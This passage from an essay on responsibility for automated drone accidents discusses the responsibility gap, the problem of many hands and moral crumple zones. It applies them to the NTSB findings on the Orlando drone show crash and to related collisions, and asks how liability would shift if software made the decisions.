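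A small gap remains after these corrections. A company could test well, find an acceptable miss rate, and still have an accident caused by a weakness that no reasonable test would have revealed. Nobody would deserve blame, just as nobody does when a well-maintained engine fails because of an undetectable flaw in the metal.

### Many hands and the nearest human

Blame can also disappear without machine learning, when so many people contribute to a decision that none of them seems responsible for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980, writing about public officials. Helen Nissenbaum later applied the idea to computing, where one product may combine the work of many programmers and suppliers.

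In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided over the Potomac River in Washington, killing 67 people. According to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), failures by the FAA and the Army in airspace design, safety oversight and risk management contributed to the collision. The NTSB's recommendations covered helicopter routes, controllers' procedures, safety management, data sharing and avoidance technology, which many different people are responsible for. Drone traffic adds private companies, whose contracts can leave each of them responsible for only one part of the system.

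Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, the nearest human can take the blame despite having had little control, which protects the technology's reputation. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

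Matthias worries that too little responsibility remains, and Elish worries that too much is assigned to one person. Both could happen after the same accident. In the invented collision, a newspaper might well lead with a supervisor who was looking at the wrong drone, although the supervisor could not have prevented the collision.

### Replies to the gap

Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), argues that we can still hold someone responsible when ordinary blame does not fit, for example by asking for an explanation or demanding changes. This seems right for the drone collision, because the manufacturer can explain its tests and retrain the detector even if nobody there was careless. Peter Königs (2022) asks for a clearer account of when gaps arise and why they would matter. For drones, the practical worry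 is that companies would take less care if they did not have to answer for accidents, and liability without fault removes much of that worry.

Others would close the gap by deciding in advance who is responsible. In 2015, Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever a military robot does, which they called "blank check" responsibility. Part 108's operations supervisor and the European duty to allocate a pilot's tasks work in a similar way, though neither makes a person responsible for whatever a drone does.

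Assigning responsibility in advance is a good way to ensure that somebody must explain, pay and make repairs. It cannot make an innocent person blameworthy, and it could create the crumple zone that Elish describes if a company gave somebody the proposed title of operations supervisor without the power to ground a drone, refuse an update or hire more staff. Whether the role avoids this will depend on how much authority companies give it.

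### Orlando: an accident made of human decisions

The Orlando drone show of 21 December 2024 is a useful test case because the flight was highly automated, yet the NTSB's final report, published in September 2026, focuses on what people did. Sky Elements withdrew two drones from a swarm of 500 small drones and then launched the rest beside Lake Eola. Several collided soon after take-off, and one hit a seven-year-old boy, who needed open-heart surgery. The local broadcaster WDBO describes the errors in *NTSB* (2026).

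The show's centre point in the software was about 5 metres off, and its heading was rotated by about 7 degrees. Together these errors moved the flight area 18 metres (59 feet) towards the spectators. The software then assigned drones to the wrong paths, and some crossed during take-off. When the crew adjusted the centre, two of the 500 drones did not receive the change.

The virtual boundary was also wrong. Twelve days earlier, Sky Elements had reduced its boundary buffer from 5 metres to 1, but the pilot had not updated the laptop. The buffer presumably set how far a drone could stray outside the planned area before the boundary took effect, so the old setting could have let drones fly up to 4 metres closer to the crowd than the new one.

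The preparations were also rushed. A few drones did not accept their launch data, so the crew restarted the whole fleet about five minutes before the show, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*. The company later proposed allowing more time on site "to reduce time pressures".

FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026) reports that the pilot lost control of 43 drones. If five more did sink in the lake, the NTSB's early count was slightly higher. The pilot let the show continue because pausing it and recovering the drones in mid-air seemed more dangerous. The remaining drones landed safely.

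Whether or not it was right to continue the show, doing so probably did not injure the boy. The drone that hit him fell after a collision early in the show, less than a minute into its flight. The decision mattered to everyone else in the park, because about 450 drones were still flying on settings that had just led to collisions.

Reactions to the accident differed on who was responsible. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the pilot's failure to position the show's centre over the launch site, and also found that Sky Elements had no formal process for a second person to check critical settings. The FAA suspended a remote pilot's licence for safety violations at the show. The boy's mother sued the company and the City of Orlando, and the parties have reached a confidential settlement that needs a judge's approval. The pilot, who had flown about 300 shows, told investigators that "maybe another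 5–10 minutes of pushback" and one more run through the checklist would have made the difference.

This case is better described as a problem of many hands, because the company changed its standard but left the update to be made separately on each laptop, and no second person checked the result. Matthias's responsibility gap does not arise here. As far as the accounts show, the software applied the settings it received, and nobody had to predict a learned behaviour.

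The pilot was not purely a crumple zone either, since he could have found the mistakes before take-off, but blaming him alone would be too harsh. Sky Elements said its procedures "were not followed that night", which is fair, but the procedures were also weak because they lacked an independent check. The company has since required two certified pilots at every show, signed checklists, independent checks, larger safety zones and locked flight settings. A second pilot is a safeguard only if the two stay coordinated, and the AAIB found that the pilots in the Coventry crash had not.

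### If software had made the decisions

Software did cause a failure in a British show that used the same model of drone. One of 540 drones wrongly calculated that it was descending, possibly because a worn motor was shaking it, and climbed out of formation. According to the AAIB, its motors cut out at 196 metres and it fell 50 metres beyond the edge of a 60-metre-wide safety zone. Nobody chose to send it there, but the operator was still responsible for maintaining the motor and sizing the zone, and the developers for software that could wrongly register vibration as a descent.

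Software can take over the Orlando decisions one at a time. Ordinary code could set the show's centre from the drones' satellite positions on the ground. If it placed the centre 18 metres off, the error would be a defect that could recur at every show until someone fixed it. Under the EU directive, the family could sue the developer without proving carelessness. In the US, they would have reason to add a product claim to the negligence claim. Copying a new boundary setting to every laptop would be even simpler for software, and the company would be responsible for the setting it chose.

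Deciding whether to stop the show is harder, and a developer might train software to do it. Suppose that in 1,000 simulated mid-air collisions, continuing injures somebody in two cases and stopping injures somebody in five. The software continues, a drone falls, and a child is hurt. On those figures the choice was sound, and nobody deserves blame for it, just as nobody would blame a pilot who made the same choice from them. But the company would have made its decision months earlier, with time to test it, while the Orlando pilot had seconds. It would therefore have less excuse than he had if the simulations had left out something obvious, such as drones falling towards the crowd.

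The consequences for individuals would change more. The FAA would have no pilot's decision to examine, so it would have to act against the company's waiver instead of someone's licence. Investigators would need the training data and simulation results rather than an interview. Part 108's duty to keep software records would probably not help them, because a light show takes place within its pilot's sight and would stay under the older rules. If one employee still had to press the start button, the waiver might name only that person.
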